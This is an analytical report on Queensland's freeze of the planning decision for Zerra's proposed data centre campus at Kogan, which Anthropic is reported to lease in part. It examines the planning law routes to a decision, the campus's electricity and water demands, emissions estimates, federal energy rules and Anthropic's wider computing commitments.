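### Zerra's reply

Zerra acknowledged in its filing that many of the submissions "raise reasonable matters" about water, power, noise, roads, housing and the scale of the project. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company took the submissions seriously and that they "reinforce that people want a greater say in how the project develops". Zerra said it was expanding its work with the community and planned to report on the changes the public had asked for.

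The concession is useful to the council, which can now ask Zerra for detailed answers on six subjects that the company has called reasonable. The promise to report on the changes people want is weaker, because it does not commit Zerra to making them, and Reuters' account does not mention any particular change or a date. Zerra could change a good deal without abandoning the project, for example by fixing routes for construction traffic, setting a noise limit at the nearest houses or voluntarily signing a community benefit agreement. The scale of the campus would be much harder to change. Approval for the first building alone would meet many of the objections but leave investors with a quarter of the campus they had planned for.

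### Where the sides really disagree

Zerra has promised to buy renewable electricity and pay for its own grid connection. Opponents ask whether this will lead to enough new generation, and who will pay if prices rise anyway. Zerra can sign its power contracts after the campus is approved, but many objectors want the supply settled first.

**Water.** Zerra's water forecasts are for the campus. Balmain is concerned about water for the whole district in a drought, including the people who would move there for work. Both could have correct figures and still disagree about whether the region has enough water.

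One reason to leave the decision to the local council is that noise, traffic and rents mainly affect people near Kogan. But electricity prices and emissions affect the whole state, which is a reason for the state to step in and to give some weight to objectors who live far away. Prenzler has asked the state government to listen to locals, though it might do so and still approve the campus.

The question of who carries the risk if Anthropic leaves has had the least public discussion. Anthropic could withdraw before its lease takes effect, or leave at the end of the term. Zerra and its lenders would lose the most money, which gives them a strong reason to find another tenant. But local families might have bought houses because of the promised careers, and electricity customers could be left paying for network upgrades built for demand that no longer existed.

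Queensland requires mining and gas companies to contribute to a state fund or provide a financial guarantee against the cost of cleaning up a site, but the scheme does not cover data centres. Unless the state extends it or the council secures something similar as part of an approval, the Western Downs would rely on the developer's finances and on a lease that the public has not seen.

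## Why Queensland froze the decision and how it will now be made

Jarrod Bleijie, Queensland's deputy premier and planning minister, ordered the freeze. He published his direction to the council on Friday 27 November in an extraordinary issue (number 72) of the Queensland Government Gazette, the state's official journal. According to AAP, the direction gives the state time to assess the project's economic and environmental effects against the "state interest", and it specifically mentions electricity supply and water security.

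Bleijie also issued a statement, which was friendlier to the industry. He said Queensland was "open for business" and wanted the jobs and investment that data centres bring. But he also wanted data centres to stay out of "people's backyards", help lower power prices, and protect the state's water and "data sovereignty", which roughly means control over where data is stored and who can access it. Lowering power prices could be the hardest of these aims to meet, because a campus as large as the one at Kogan is unlikely to do so unless it brings a lot of new generation.

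### The legal basis

Press reports do not specify which section of the Planning Act 2016 Bleijie used, but it was almost certainly section 95, which lets the minister order a council not to decide an application for a stated period of at least 20 business days. Bleijie used the same section in January 2025 to pause three wind farm applications for four months. *Direction to Chief Executive of the Planning Act 2016* (Queensland Government Gazette, 2025), which ordered that pause, calls the wind farms "complex and significant projects" in relation to their potential social, economic and environmental impacts. AAP quotes nearly identical words from the Kogan direction.

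Two news reports give different sources for the description of the campus as "a complex and significant project". Constantin attributes it to the joint statement from Anthropic and the developer, while AAP attributes it to the direction. AAP is probably right, because the phrase looks like the planning department's standard wording. The companies may have repeated it, but it does not appear in the parts of their statement that AAP quotes.

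Under the version of the Act that the Queensland Government had online in May 2025, this kind of ministerial direction stops the whole process for administering an application, although most reports say only that the council's decision is on hold. The process resumes from where it stopped on the day after the period ends, or earlier if the minister intervenes again. The 2025 order likewise suspended the assessment of the wind farms.

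Bleijie said the government would keep working with the council on the assessment. The council cannot take the next formal step, but officials can still study the grid and the water supply, and Zerra can prepare better answers to the objections.

The minister may use these powers only where a state interest is involved, but any effect on the economy or environment of part of the state can qualify. He did not have to consult anyone first, but within 14 sitting days he must table a report in Parliament explaining what he considered. Parliament usually sits for three days in a sitting week and takes a long summer break, so the report may not appear until after the freeze has ended.

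Section 95 also lets the minister:

- order the council to decide within a stated period
- dictate conditions for any approval
- order a preliminary approval for all or part of a project, which accepts it in principle but does not allow building to start.

The list does not include an order to refuse. To refuse the campus himself, Bleijie must first take the application away from the council.

### When the freeze ends

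The Act's definition of a business day excludes the days between 26 December and 1 January. According to the law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley, Queensland's general definition also excludes public holidays in the place where the relevant action is to be taken. Local show days can affect the count too, but they generally fall later in the year.

Counting from Monday 30 November, the first business day after the direction, gives this result:

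| Period | Days left out, apart from weekends | Business days | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November | none | 1 | 1 |
| December | Christmas Day and the days after it | 18 | 19 |
| January | New Year's Day, Australia Day | 19 | 38 |
| February | none | 20 | 58 |
| 1–2 March | none | 2 | 60 |

The freeze therefore ends on Tuesday 2 March 2027, and the council's process restarts the next day. These dates could shift slightly if the direction's wording starts the freeze on a different day.

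AAP and the headline of Stafford (2026), *State orders 60-day freeze on huge data centre plans amid community backlash*, both understate the length of the freeze. Sixty calendar days would end on 26 January, five weeks too early. The difference matters because the last day of the freeze is also the minister's deadline for taking over the application.

### What the federal agency decided

Two days before the freeze, the federal environment regulator found that the campus was not a controlled action, so it did not need federal environmental approval. AAP and *State tells council to pause development decision on Western Downs Digital Park* (Howland, 2026) both reported this finding as an environmental approval.

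The test is whether a project is likely to have a significant impact on certain things the EPBC Act protects. Sean gives threatened species and listed wetlands as examples. The result is therefore useful evidence about wildlife, though it is not surprising, since the site is a working cattle property with a feedlot. But the test does not cover electricity prices, noise, traffic or rents. The Act protects water resources only from coal mining and gas projects, so the campus's water use would not have triggered an assessment in its own right. The finding therefore leaves most of the objectors' concerns to the council or the state.

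It also applies only to the project Zerra described, which had 1.44 GW of computing load. If Zerra later wanted to build the six buildings in its engineer's electrical design, or a gas plant for everyday use, it might have to go back to the regulator.

### What the council was doing

The council is the assessment manager, the Act's term for the body that processes and decides an application. Because the application went through public notification, at least part of it must be subject to impact assessment, the more demanding of Queensland's two main types. In the other type, code assessment, a council checks a project against set criteria and the public has no formal say. The three wind farms in the 2025 pause were all subject to code assessment.

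Queensland's assessment rules normally give a council 35 business days to decide an application like this one once the earlier stages are complete, although the developer can agree to more time. If the council runs over, the developer can treat the application as refused and go to court. Sean reports that the mayor said the council has no deadline, which can't be quite right legally. The mayor may have meant that no date had been set, or that the council expected Zerra to agree to extensions.

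If all 35 days remain when the process restarts on 3 March, they will end in late April 2027. Some may have passed before the freeze, and the council can decide sooner.

### How a call-in would work

Howland reports that the state is considering a call-in, in which the planning minister takes over an application from a council and decides it. The minister must first send notice of the proposed call-in to the council, the developer, any referral agencies (other bodies with a formal role in the assessment) and everyone he knows to have made a submission. At Kogan that means roughly 600 people and organisations, so the news would be public almost immediately.

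They then have a period set by regulation to respond, and the minister must consider what they say. After that, he has up to 20 business days to issue the call-in notice itself, in which he gives his reasons and states the point from which the assessment restarts.

The minister can normally call in an application even after a council has decided it. The freeze removes that option when it ends, because the Act bars a call-in after a period in which the minister has told a council not to decide. Bleijie therefore needs to issue the final notice by 2 March. The first notice would probably have to go out by early or mid-February to allow time for responses.

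After a call-in, the minister can assess the application himself or have the council assess it before he decides. Once any remaining steps are complete, he has 30 business days to decide, which he can extend to 50. If he called in the application on the last possible day and restarted it at the decision stage, his decision would be due around mid-April, or mid-May with the extension.

He would also have much more freedom than the council. He may consider anything he thinks relevant and ignore the referral agencies' advice. He can also decide only part of an application and leave the rest to the council, so he could approve the first building, which Anthropic is thought to have leased, and postpone the argument about the other three.

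Both sides lose the ordinary right of appeal, because nobody can take a called-in decision to the Planning and Environment Court, which hears most planning disputes in Queensland. A challenge would have to go to the Supreme Court and show that the minister went beyond his legal powers (a jurisdictional error), not just that he made a bad decision.

### The new planning framework and the draft rules

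According to Constantin's summary of Reuters' reporting, the freeze gives the state time to finish a planning framework for weighing the effects of data centres on electricity, water and local communities. Constantin also reports that Queensland is working on rules that would move approvals from regional councils to the state and require developers to show community support. Neither Constantin nor AAP gives the wording of the rules, a size threshold or a start date.

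Queensland made a similar change for large batteries in December 2025, when the state took over decisions on projects of 50 MW or more. Projects of that size also come under the rules on social impact assessments and community benefit agreements.

If the state copies that model for data centres, "community support" may mean a signed agreement with a council. That test would be very different from winning a local vote or having more supporters than opponents among the submissions, which Zerra would certainly fail. A council agreement is also achievable in this district. Energy-Storage.news' *Queensland government says it, not councils, will decide on battery storage projects* carries a notice from October 2026 that the developer Eku Energy had signed benefit agreements with two councils, including Western Downs.

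It is not yet known whether the data centre rules will apply to an application Zerra lodged in August. Queensland councils usually assess a project under the planning rules in force when the developer applied, although they may give some weight to later ones. The rule changes for batteries were harsher. Energy-Storage.news reports that some applications that councils had accepted but not decided by 12 December became "not properly made", so those developers lost their place in the queue.

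The same treatment at Kogan would be worse for Zerra than the freeze, because Zerra would probably have to assess the social impacts, negotiate a benefit agreement and apply again, this time to the state. Bleijie's statement gives some reason to doubt that the government will do this. He referred to continuing the current assessment, and he would hardly need to pause an application that he was about to cancel. But he could also have paused it to stop the council from deciding before new rules took effect.

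If the minister called in the application, he would not have to assess it under the rules in force when the developer applied. He could judge the campus against the new framework even if the framework officially covered only future projects. This is one practical reason for the state to prefer a call-in, especially if the framework is ready by February.

### Possible routes to a decision

| Route | Who decides | Likely timing | Zerra's right of appeal | Objectors' right of appeal |
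|---|---|---|---|---|
| The freeze runs out | Council | After 2 March, possibly late April | Against a refusal or conditions | Against an approval or its conditions |
| The minister orders a decision | Council, perhaps with conditions he sets | He must allow at least 20 business days | Same as above | Same as above |
| Call-in | Minister | Around mid-April to mid-May at the latest, if few steps remain | None, except for jurisdictional error | None, except for jurisdictional error |
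| Second pause | Nobody until it ends | At least 20 more business days | Depends on the later decision | Depends on the later decision |
| New rules cover the application | Probably the state | Unknown | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules |

If the state does nothing more, **the council will decide**. It could approve the campus, approve it with conditions or refuse it. The Queensland Government's *Planning Act 2016* (2016) generally requires an appeal to the Planning and Environment Court to start within 20 business days of the decision notice. Objectors can appeal only if their submissions met the formal requirements. With so many objectors, an approval would quite likely be appealed, and construction would normally have to wait for the result.

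After the 2025 pause, the minister used this route to order officials to decide two wind farm applications. The Queensland Government's *Minister's directions and notices* lists an order on 5 March, about seven weeks into the four months, for the Bungaban wind farm, which is partly in the Western Downs, and another a month later for the Wongalee wind farm. By mid-April it listed no further order for the third wind farm. Officials approved Bungaban with conditions, according to the Queensland Government's *Report to the Legislative Assembly*.

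So a pause under this minister can end early and can end in approval. The comparison is limited, though, because state officials were already handling the wind farm applications, so Bleijie did not have to take them from a council. The public also had not had a formal chance to object to the wind farms.

The minister may be able to extend the freeze. The Act lets him give a further direction while it lasts, and its wording does not appear to rule out a second order not to decide. It is less clear whether that would also give him more time for a call-in, because a court might treat the end of the first period as final. He could avoid that risk by acting before 2 March.

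The minister can also have the state take over a project by declaring it state facilitated development, an option that press reports on Kogan have not mentioned. The head of the planning department then decides the project, again without the ordinary appeals. The bar on late call-ins does not mention this power, so it might still be available after the freeze. But Parliament created it in a 2024 housing supply law, and it applies only to priority projects with an urban purpose. An industrial use can count as urban, but a data centre on a cattle property 37 km from Dalby would not easily fit that description.

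Any of these routes could lead to **approval with conditions**, which is probably the most likely result if the campus goes ahead. Conditions could limit noise, fix construction traffic routes, require security money for roads or pipes, or prevent Zerra from starting later buildings until it has shown where their water will come from. Zerra could appeal conditions set by the council but not those in a called-in decision.

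Conditions would also partly address the complaint that residents have been given only assurances. Breaching a planning approval is an offence in Queensland, and anyone, even someone with no property nearby, can ask the Planning and Environment Court for an enforcement order. A farmer near Kogan could therefore take Zerra to court for breaching a condition, which she could not do if the company had only made a promise in a press release.

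If the council refused the application, Zerra could appeal, or change the design and apply again. A refusal by the minister would be close to final for this application. It would also embarrass the government, because the premier himself announced Anthropic's lease to Parliament.

### The reactions

Mayor Andrew Smith backed the freeze on 1 December. He said the community deserved to know that "the right questions have been asked" and that the project's possible impacts were properly understood before anyone decided. His position is compatible with his enthusiasm in September. The freeze may also have been a relief, because without it a regional council would have had to rule on one of the biggest industrial projects in the country while the state was still writing the guidance.

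Western Downs Says Pause supported the delay, which gave it more or less what it had asked for. Zerra and Anthropic also welcomed the delay, though it held up their own project, and said in a joint statement that they were confident of continuing to work with the state and the council. The minister may soon be considering their application, so they have good reason to be polite about him, and the statement is weak evidence that they are content with the delay.

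None of these reactions, as reported, mentions appeals. But the freeze leaves open the one established route that would remove the local group's members' right to appeal against an approval. Zerra would also lose its right to appeal against a refusal, but with almost 600 objections on file, it may well prefer that neither side can appeal.

### Careful planning or a response to the backlash?

The official explanation is reasonable, if incomplete. The campus would affect power supply across Queensland, and the state's framework for assessing that is unfinished. Bleijie had used this approach before Kogan, when he paused the wind farms in 2025 partly to reconsider how the state assessed them.

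But the government knew most of this much earlier. The size of the campus has been public since August. Later that month Premier David Crisafulli was trying to attract more data centres and promising to fight a federal push to make them use renewable power, according to The New Daily's *State to defy federal govt on rules for data centres* (2026). In September he presented Anthropic's lease as a success, without waiting for a framework. The amount of opposition changed more than anything else between then and the end of November. A photo caption in AAP's report says community concern prompted the review, though the parts of the direction that AAP quotes do not mention the objections.

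The timing also has a more ordinary explanation. Public submissions closed on 11 November, which brought the council closer to being able to decide. An order not to decide would have achieved little in September, before a decision was possible, and the minister would have needed to act around the time submissions closed whatever they contained.

Bleijie probably had both motives. The state's planning rules did have a gap, and the backlash made it politically damaging to let the council go ahead before the state filled it. Nothing in his statement suggests that he wants to stop the campus. The report he has to table in Parliament should make his reasons clearer, since it must set out what he considered before he gave the direction.

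## Whether the grid and the water supply can carry the campus

The direction behind the freeze mentions both electricity supply and water security, but electricity is a much bigger problem. At full size, the campus could use more than a quarter as much electricity as all of Queensland does now. The finished buildings would probably need less water than the cattle they would replace.

### Checking the "one quarter" claim

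MacroBusiness compares the campus's maximum use of 47 GWh a day with Queensland's daily consumption of around 170 GWh. The campus's maximum is about 28 per cent of the state's consumption, slightly more than a quarter. At that maximum, the campus would draw an average of 1.96 GW, against about 7.1 GW for the whole state.

| | Average demand | Energy per day | Compared with Queensland's 170 GWh |
|---|---|---|---|
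| First building, computers only | 0.36 GW | 8.6 GWh | 5% |
| First building, a quarter of the reported maximum | 0.49 GW | 11.8 GWh | 7% |
| Four buildings, computers only | 1.44 GW | 34.6 GWh | 20% |
| Four buildings, reported maximum | 1.96 GW | 47 GWh | 28% |

Hannam reports that analysts estimate up to a fifth, which is consistent with this. That matches what the computers would use if they ran constantly, not counting cooling. It is also close to the campus's share of a state total of 217 GWh, which would include the campus.

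All these figures depend on the campus running near its maximum demand. To use 47 GWh a day, it would have to average 91 per cent of that maximum. Data centres usually average less, because operators keep a margin for hot weather and some machines are always idle or under repair. At 70 per cent, the campus would use about 36 GWh a day, or 21 per cent of the state's current consumption.

The first building, which is probably all that Anthropic has leased, would still use a very large amount of electricity. The coal-fired Kogan Creek power station, which Craze lists as a neighbour of the site, can generate about 750 MW. At its reported maximum demand, the building would use about two-thirds of that.

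MacroBusiness also equates the full campus with roughly 1.5 million average households. That figure looks too low because each household would have to use 31 kWh a day, and the average Australian home uses less than 20. About 2.5 million homes is a closer estimate.

Daily totals also don't show demand in the hours that matter most to a grid operator. Queensland's demand peaks at about 11 GW on hot summer evenings, when solar output is falling and the campus's air cooling would need more power. Supplying another 2 GW at that hour would be difficult. On a mild, sunny day, the grid can have more solar power than it can easily use, so a large customer with steady demand would help.

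### How the power would reach the site

According to Voltgrid News, Zerra says the campus will draw its electricity from the national electricity market, which links Australia's eastern and southern states. The company says it will do this with the state government and Powerlink, the state-owned company that runs Queensland's transmission network.

The physical connection to the grid looks straightforward. w.media reports that the Braemar substation operates at both 275 and 330 kilovolts, and that smaller substations on the site would reduce the voltage to 33 kilovolts for the buildings.

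Building 600 metres of line is easy, but it is harder to know whether the rest of the network could bring 2 GW to Braemar when nearby power stations are not running or a major line has failed. Planners normally require the system to survive the loss of any single large line, transformer or generator. If the system could not do that with the campus connected, Powerlink would have to strengthen the network, perhaps far from Kogan.

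The batteries in Zerra's first stage steady the supply and cover short power cuts, but they do not reduce how much electricity the campus needs from elsewhere.

When the grid voltage dips, a data centre may switch to its own batteries to protect its computers. The sudden loss of such a large load can cause problems for everyone else on the grid. In July 2024, data centres using about 1,500 MW did this in northern Virginia after a fault on a power line, and grid operators had to act quickly to stop the voltage rising too far. A 2 GW site would need strict rules on when it may disconnect. Regulators are already working on such rules. *FY26 Record Results and Record FY27 Growth Guidance* (2026), from the data centre operator NEXTDC, mentions a technical group on connection standards.

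### The 5.4 GW nearby

Zerra puts the region's generation and storage at 5.4 GW, two and a half times the likely maximum site demand of the four buildings. That figure is the equipment's maximum possible output, so the margin will be smaller when the equipment is producing less.

The 400 MW Western Downs Green Power Hub averages a little over 100 MW across a year because it produces nothing at night. Batteries store energy but don't generate it. According to Open Electricity's *Western Downs*, the large battery in the district can deliver 540 MW for up to two hours. It could power the first building at full demand for those two hours, but another source would then have to recharge it. If Zerra counts this battery towards the 5.4 GW, the battery makes up a tenth of that total.

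Coal and gas power stations can run at night, but other customers already use much of their power. If the campus took it, another generator would have to produce more to replace it. Some gas stations could run for longer, because their electricity is expensive and they run mainly when prices are high. The extra hours could supply part of the campus, but would raise prices and emissions.

Powerlink would settle most of the argument about the network if it published a connection study showing how much power would be available at Braemar on the hottest evening with a major line out of service, and what any upgrades would cost. The Australian Energy Market Operator could then test whether the state would have enough generation for one, two, three or four buildings, since Queensland might well be able to supply one long before it could supply four.

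### Renewable contracts on a coal and gas grid

Zerra has promised to buy renewable power, but the electricity reaching Kogan will come from whatever mix of generators is running. Under a typical power purchase agreement, a wind or solar farm sells its output into the market and the buyer pays an agreed price for it. The buyer can then claim the same amount of renewable electricity, even if coal was powering its computers at the time.

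The contract helps the climate if it pays for a wind or solar farm that nobody would otherwise have built. A Greenpeace report led by the climate analyst Ketan Joshi found that many of the solar and wind projects behind such deals were already close to completion, so they probably did not depend on the data centre's money, according to the Benalla Ensign. The report presents renewable energy credits, which a company can buy without supporting a new project, as even less likely to help.

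The industry has rejected this kind of criticism. According to Information Age, Belinda Dennett of Data Centres Australia argues that the same logic would count against electric cars and household electrification, which also raise demand. She also says that moving computing back into office basements would be 67 per cent less energy efficient. The first argument is fair, though it doesn't address Joshi's point about contracts. The second has little relevance to Kogan, because office basements aren't a realistic alternative for hundreds of megawatts of AI chips.

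At 47 GWh a day, the campus would use about 17 TWh a year. The Green Power Hub produces roughly 1 TWh a year, so it would take about 17 solar farms of that size to match the full campus's use, and four or five to match the first building's.

That would balance the annual totals but leave the campus without solar power at night. To cover 14 hours of darkness from batteries alone, the full campus would need about 27 GWh of storage, or 25 times what the Western Downs battery holds. The first building would need about six such batteries. A mix with plenty of wind power would need less storage, though some nights have little wind.

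Zerra could let the public assess its promise by publishing a list of its contracts. The list would need to include each project's size, its opening date and whether its owners had already decided to build it. Comparing the contracted output with the campus's demand hour by hour would show how often the campus relied on coal and gas.

### Would Zerra build its own gas plant?

Howland reports that Zerra has not ruled out dedicated gas generation on the site. According to w.media, the application says the campus will get access over time to "electricity from nearby generation" as well as from the transmission network. This could mean a direct supply from one of the large power stations nearby, most of which burn gas or coal, or from a new plant or new wind and solar farms.

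Gas would supply power at night and reduce the need for transmission. An efficient gas plant also emits less carbon dioxide per unit of electricity than Queensland's current coal-heavy mix. At a typical 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, supplying the whole campus with gas would release about 7 million tonnes a year. But the grid should get cleaner as coal stations close, while a new gas plant could run for 25 years or more.

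Fuel would also be a serious constraint. A gas plant supplying the full campus would burn about 120 petajoules a year, close to a quarter of eastern Australia's current gas use, excluding exports. Using gas for one building, or only on cold, windless evenings, is much more plausible. Zerra's promise of renewable contracts does not rule out either, since it could sign those contracts and still run a gas plant.

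### Is it the most polluting proposal in Australia?

The Climate Council, an advocacy group, ranked the campus as Australia's most polluting data centre proposal after analysing nine large proposals with the Carbon Zero Initiative, according to Howland. The council's *POLLUTION PIPELINE* (2026) estimates that the campus could add 8.3 million tonnes of climate pollution a year by 2035, more than the Stanwell coal power station in central Queensland. In September the council had put the figure at 6.6 million.

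The Queenslander's *Dirty data* (2026) reports that seven of the nine proposals would connect to the grid and two would run on dedicated gas plants. It puts their total at 39.7 million tonnes. Its state totals are consistent with Kogan ranking first but do not prove it, because three proposals in Victoria add up to 17.7 million tonnes, and one of them could exceed Kogan's 8.3 million if the other two were small.

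The estimate depends on two large assumptions: that developers build the projects in full, and that they do not match their demand with new renewable generation and storage. The second assumes that Zerra's promise achieves nothing. The Climate Council states this condition clearly, but Howland's summary of the ranking leaves it out.

If the campus used 17 TWh a year, the estimate of 8.3 million tonnes would mean emissions of about 0.48 tonnes per megawatt-hour. If the estimate covers only the 1.44 GW of computers running constantly, the rate is 0.66 tonnes, close to the recent average for Queensland's grid. That would leave out cooling, but would also assume that the grid hardly gets cleaner by 2035.

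The figure of 8.3 million tonnes is a reasonable warning of what could happen if new renewable supply doesn't match any of the campus's demand, but it is a poor forecast of what Zerra has said it will do. On the same assumptions, the first building would account for about 2 million tonnes. If new renewable supply actually matched half the campus's demand, the total would fall by roughly half.

The Climate Council's *Queensland Government would raise power prices and pollution with data centre gamble* estimates that Queensland's wholesale power prices would rise 14 per cent by 2035 if data centres could expand without renewable requirements. Wholesale power makes up only about a third of a typical household bill, so the bill would rise by about 5 per cent. The estimate covers the whole industry, and some of the increase would happen without Kogan because the state is part of a shared market.

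### The fight over federal rules

The federal government has been trying to make this new supply compulsory. The Riverine Herald reported that, at an early stage, every state and federal energy minister except Queensland's favoured requiring new data centres to offset all their electricity use with renewables. The federal energy minister, Chris Bowen, said data centres were welcome but would have to bring their own supply.

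On 28 July, energy ministers agreed to develop rules that would treat data centres as "market participants" in the national electricity market, with obligations like those of power stations and electricity retailers. Queensland and the Northern Territory objected, Argus Media reports. They also resisted other options from the Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the market's rules. One option would have required a data centre to invest in renewable generation in its own state or territory.

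The federal government originally wanted every state and territory to agree to its data centre energy rules, which gave each of them a veto. By late August it was ready to go ahead without Queensland. *Australia is preparing to impose its data centre energy rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the policy as "causer pays", meaning that a data centre that creates new demand should pay for new renewable generation to meet it. The New Daily reported that under the plan, data centres would have to add more renewable energy to the grid than they took out. At full size, Kogan would have to add more than 17 TWh a year.

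Premier David Crisafulli wanted a "technology-agnostic" framework in which coal and gas could also count. Both sides had a reasonable argument. Without new supply, a campus of this size would compete with households for existing power. But wind and solar alone would not keep it running every night, and Queensland has coal and gas stations that can run overnight.

The prime minister and state leaders were due to discuss the plan on 26 August at National Cabinet, their regular joint meeting. Queensland claimed a victory afterwards. 4BC's *QLD secures energy win for data centers despite Canberra pushback* (2026) introduces an interview with state minister Dale Last about a deal that lets local data centres use existing power sources instead of relying only on renewables.

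NEXTDC told investors on 27 August that the national framework was "recommendations only", with changes phasing in from 2027, and that the proposed energy reforms would apply when a project sought a new grid connection and planning approval. NEXTDC wanted to reassure shareholders that its existing contracts were safe, but its description of the framework is consistent with Queensland's. If the framework only makes recommendations, it leaves states free to keep using coal and gas.

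The federal government is still pursuing a binding law. In November, The Queenslander reported that the government expected to have draft legislation before the end of the year. A law might face a constitutional challenge, because the federal and state governments have traditionally regulated energy together. Dan Tehan, the opposition's energy spokesman, has asked which constitutional power Bowen would use.

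**The rules do not bind the Western Downs project yet, but they could.** According to NEXTDC, the new rules would apply at planning approval and grid connection. Zerra has no planning approval, and no report mentions a completed grid connection agreement. The federal rules will not apply to an A$200 million data centre on the Sunshine Coast because it is already under construction, according to Sunshine Coast News (2026).

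The freeze pushes any approval into 2027, which makes the rules more likely to apply to the Kogan campus. Whether they do depends largely on the cut-off date. The Climate Council wants the law to cover every data centre above 30 MW that starts operating after March 2026, which would include the campus even if Zerra won approval first. But the government could choose a later date.

The New Daily also reported plans to keep data centres away from homes, schools and prime agricultural land. Those limits should affect Zerra less, since planners have already set the Kogan site aside for heavy industry. Anthropic's non-binding agreement to follow the federal expectations would still apply if Queensland allowed a dirtier power supply.

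### Water for the buildings

Many data centres use a lot of water because they cool their equipment by evaporating it. Zerra plans to use air cooling and closed loops instead. Liquid carries heat away from the equipment, fans blow air across radiators to cool the liquid, and the liquid then recirculates. This saves water but usually takes more electricity, especially on hot days.

According to Voltgrid News, Zerra models the first building's water use at 21 kilolitres a day (a kilolitre is 1,000 litres). On-site recycling would provide 8 kilolitres, and the other 13 would be raw water. Citing the application, w.media gives a different figure of 16.5 kilolitres a day for each building, of which 10.6 would be drinking water.

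The application also gives an annual total of 4.8 million litres per building. That is about 13 kilolitres a day, so the total may count only the water still needed after recycling. Craze reports 16.5 kilolitres for the whole centre, but w.media's more specific account makes clear that this figure is for one building.

The estimates are believable for a building that uses almost no water for cooling. If the building had 350 workers, a quarter of the number forecast for the campus, 21 kilolitres a day would provide 60 litres per worker for taps, toilets, showers and cleaning.

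The finished campus of four buildings would use between 66 and 84 kilolitres of water a day, perhaps an eighth as much as the cattle that were on the site in October. Feedlot cattle drink very roughly 40 litres each a day, so the herd of 16,000 would have needed about 640 kilolitres. The district may not save any water, though, if the owner moves the cattle to another property nearby.

Craze reports that Zerra prefers to use rainwater, supplemented by recycled water and an existing dam. This could work even in a dry year. If the first building's roof covered 18,000 square metres, half its floor area, 300 millimetres of rain would supply 5.4 million litres. That is slightly more than the annual requirement, before allowing for leaks and evaporation. The district usually gets about twice that much rain, but Zerra would need large tanks to last through months without rain.

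Filling the cooling system is a bigger problem. Each building needs about 26.9 million litres for a one-off flush and fill, which is as much as the first building would use in three and a half years at its daily rate of use. Some of that water would pick up dirt and chemicals from the pipes. Zerra would have to treat it or take it away, but the published accounts do not explain how.

Construction needs even more water. The application allows for up to 322 kilolitres a day at the peak, plus 200 for dust control and other building work. A year at that combined rate would use more water than running all four buildings for six years.

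For construction, Zerra proposes to use mostly treated water from nearby gas operations. That would avoid drawing on town supplies, but farmers in the region already irrigate with treated gas water and might want more of it in a drought. Zerra would also need an agreement with a gas company, and QGC, one of the largest nearby, is asking the council to hold back approval.

All these figures come from the developer's side. Voltgrid News reports that the council has not verified Zerra's model and that Zerra says its figures may change as the design develops. A gas plant could change them greatly, because some gas plants use water for cooling.

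### Water for everyone else

Liza Balmain's concern about a bigger population looks better founded than the fear that cooling will drain the district's water supply. If all 1,400 permanent workers moved to the Western Downs, each in a household of two or three people, and each person used 200 litres a day, they would need about 700 kilolitres a day, eight times as much as the campus. If only half the workers were newcomers, their households would still use about four times as much as the campus.

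The construction village could have a similar effect for a few years. At the same rate, its 1,500 residents would use 300 kilolitres a day. That is close to the application's forecast of 322, so the forecast may already include them.

Towns such as Dalby would have to supply water to most of the permanent newcomers. The council received A$4.17 million from the state earlier this year for water infrastructure in Dalby, according to Craze, and the mayor linked the money to future growth. More pipes and treatment plants help a town deliver water, but they don't guarantee enough of it in a long drought.

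An independent engineer could settle the argument about the buildings' water use by testing Zerra's model against a repeat of the 2019 drought, including the initial fill. The engineer would need a signed agreement for the gas water that states volumes and dates, and a plan for the water left over from flushing the pipes. To settle the dispute about the district's water, the council would need to produce a separate forecast covering new households, the workers' village and other projects that would use the same supply.

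## How the site fits Anthropic's other computing deals

Anthropic has signed up for roughly 15 GW of computing capacity around the world. If its Queensland lease covers one 360 MW building, the site would add a little over 2 per cent to that total. Dollar figures in this section are US dollars unless marked A$.

### Where Anthropic gets its computing

Anthropic rents almost everything its models run on. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Over the same six months, the leases it had signed but not yet started grew from about $50 billion to $321 billion. These figures come from the IPO prospectus Anthropic published on 26 October.

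In an amendment on 10 November, Anthropic reported a higher total of $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). About half falls before the end of 2030, and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a much lower total from the first version of the prospectus, partly because published totals count different sets of contracts. It is unclear whether the $900.9 billion includes the Kogan lease, which may never take effect.

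Nearly a third of the money is for three cloud providers, companies that rent out computers in their data centres. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Google will get at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Anthropic also expects to buy another $125 billion to $150 billion of computing on Google's own AI chips (TPUs) between 2028 and 2031, but its table of commitments doesn't include that estimate.

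SpaceX is another large supplier. Forlini reports that Anthropic signed a series of deals with SpaceX between May and October for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. According to inter.capital, the first contract costs $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end it with 90 days' notice.

Anthropic's cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have invested in the company and sell its models, but they also compete with it. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" when capacity is short.

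Under a strategy Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and run the building, while Anthropic leases the space and arranges its own chips. The Kogan lease looks like a deal of this kind, though reports on the campus do not use the name. Forlini puts the rent under Anthropic Direct at $125.2 billion over five years. Most of that is probably for chips, because Anthropic's equipment leases last five years, according to Global Data Center Hub, while some of its power and building contracts run for 20.

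### The deals side by side

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* that Anthropic's $45 billion deal with Nscale, a London company, covers a campus in West Virginia. Kobie (2026) writes in *Reports* that the deal is for 460 MW and lasts six years. The two companies have also discussed adding a second deal of about the same value, according to Holloway (2026) in *Nscale, Anthropic Talks Point to Second $45bn Compute Deal*.

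In Kentucky, Anthropic has leased about 401 MW for 20 years from TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that now also develops data centres. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* takes those terms from TeraWulf's filing. Voltgrid News puts the lease at $19 billion and reports that Google has given it a backstop. It also reports talks over a campus in Edmonton, Canada, with a 920 MW gas plant. Anthropic's share of that campus is not public.

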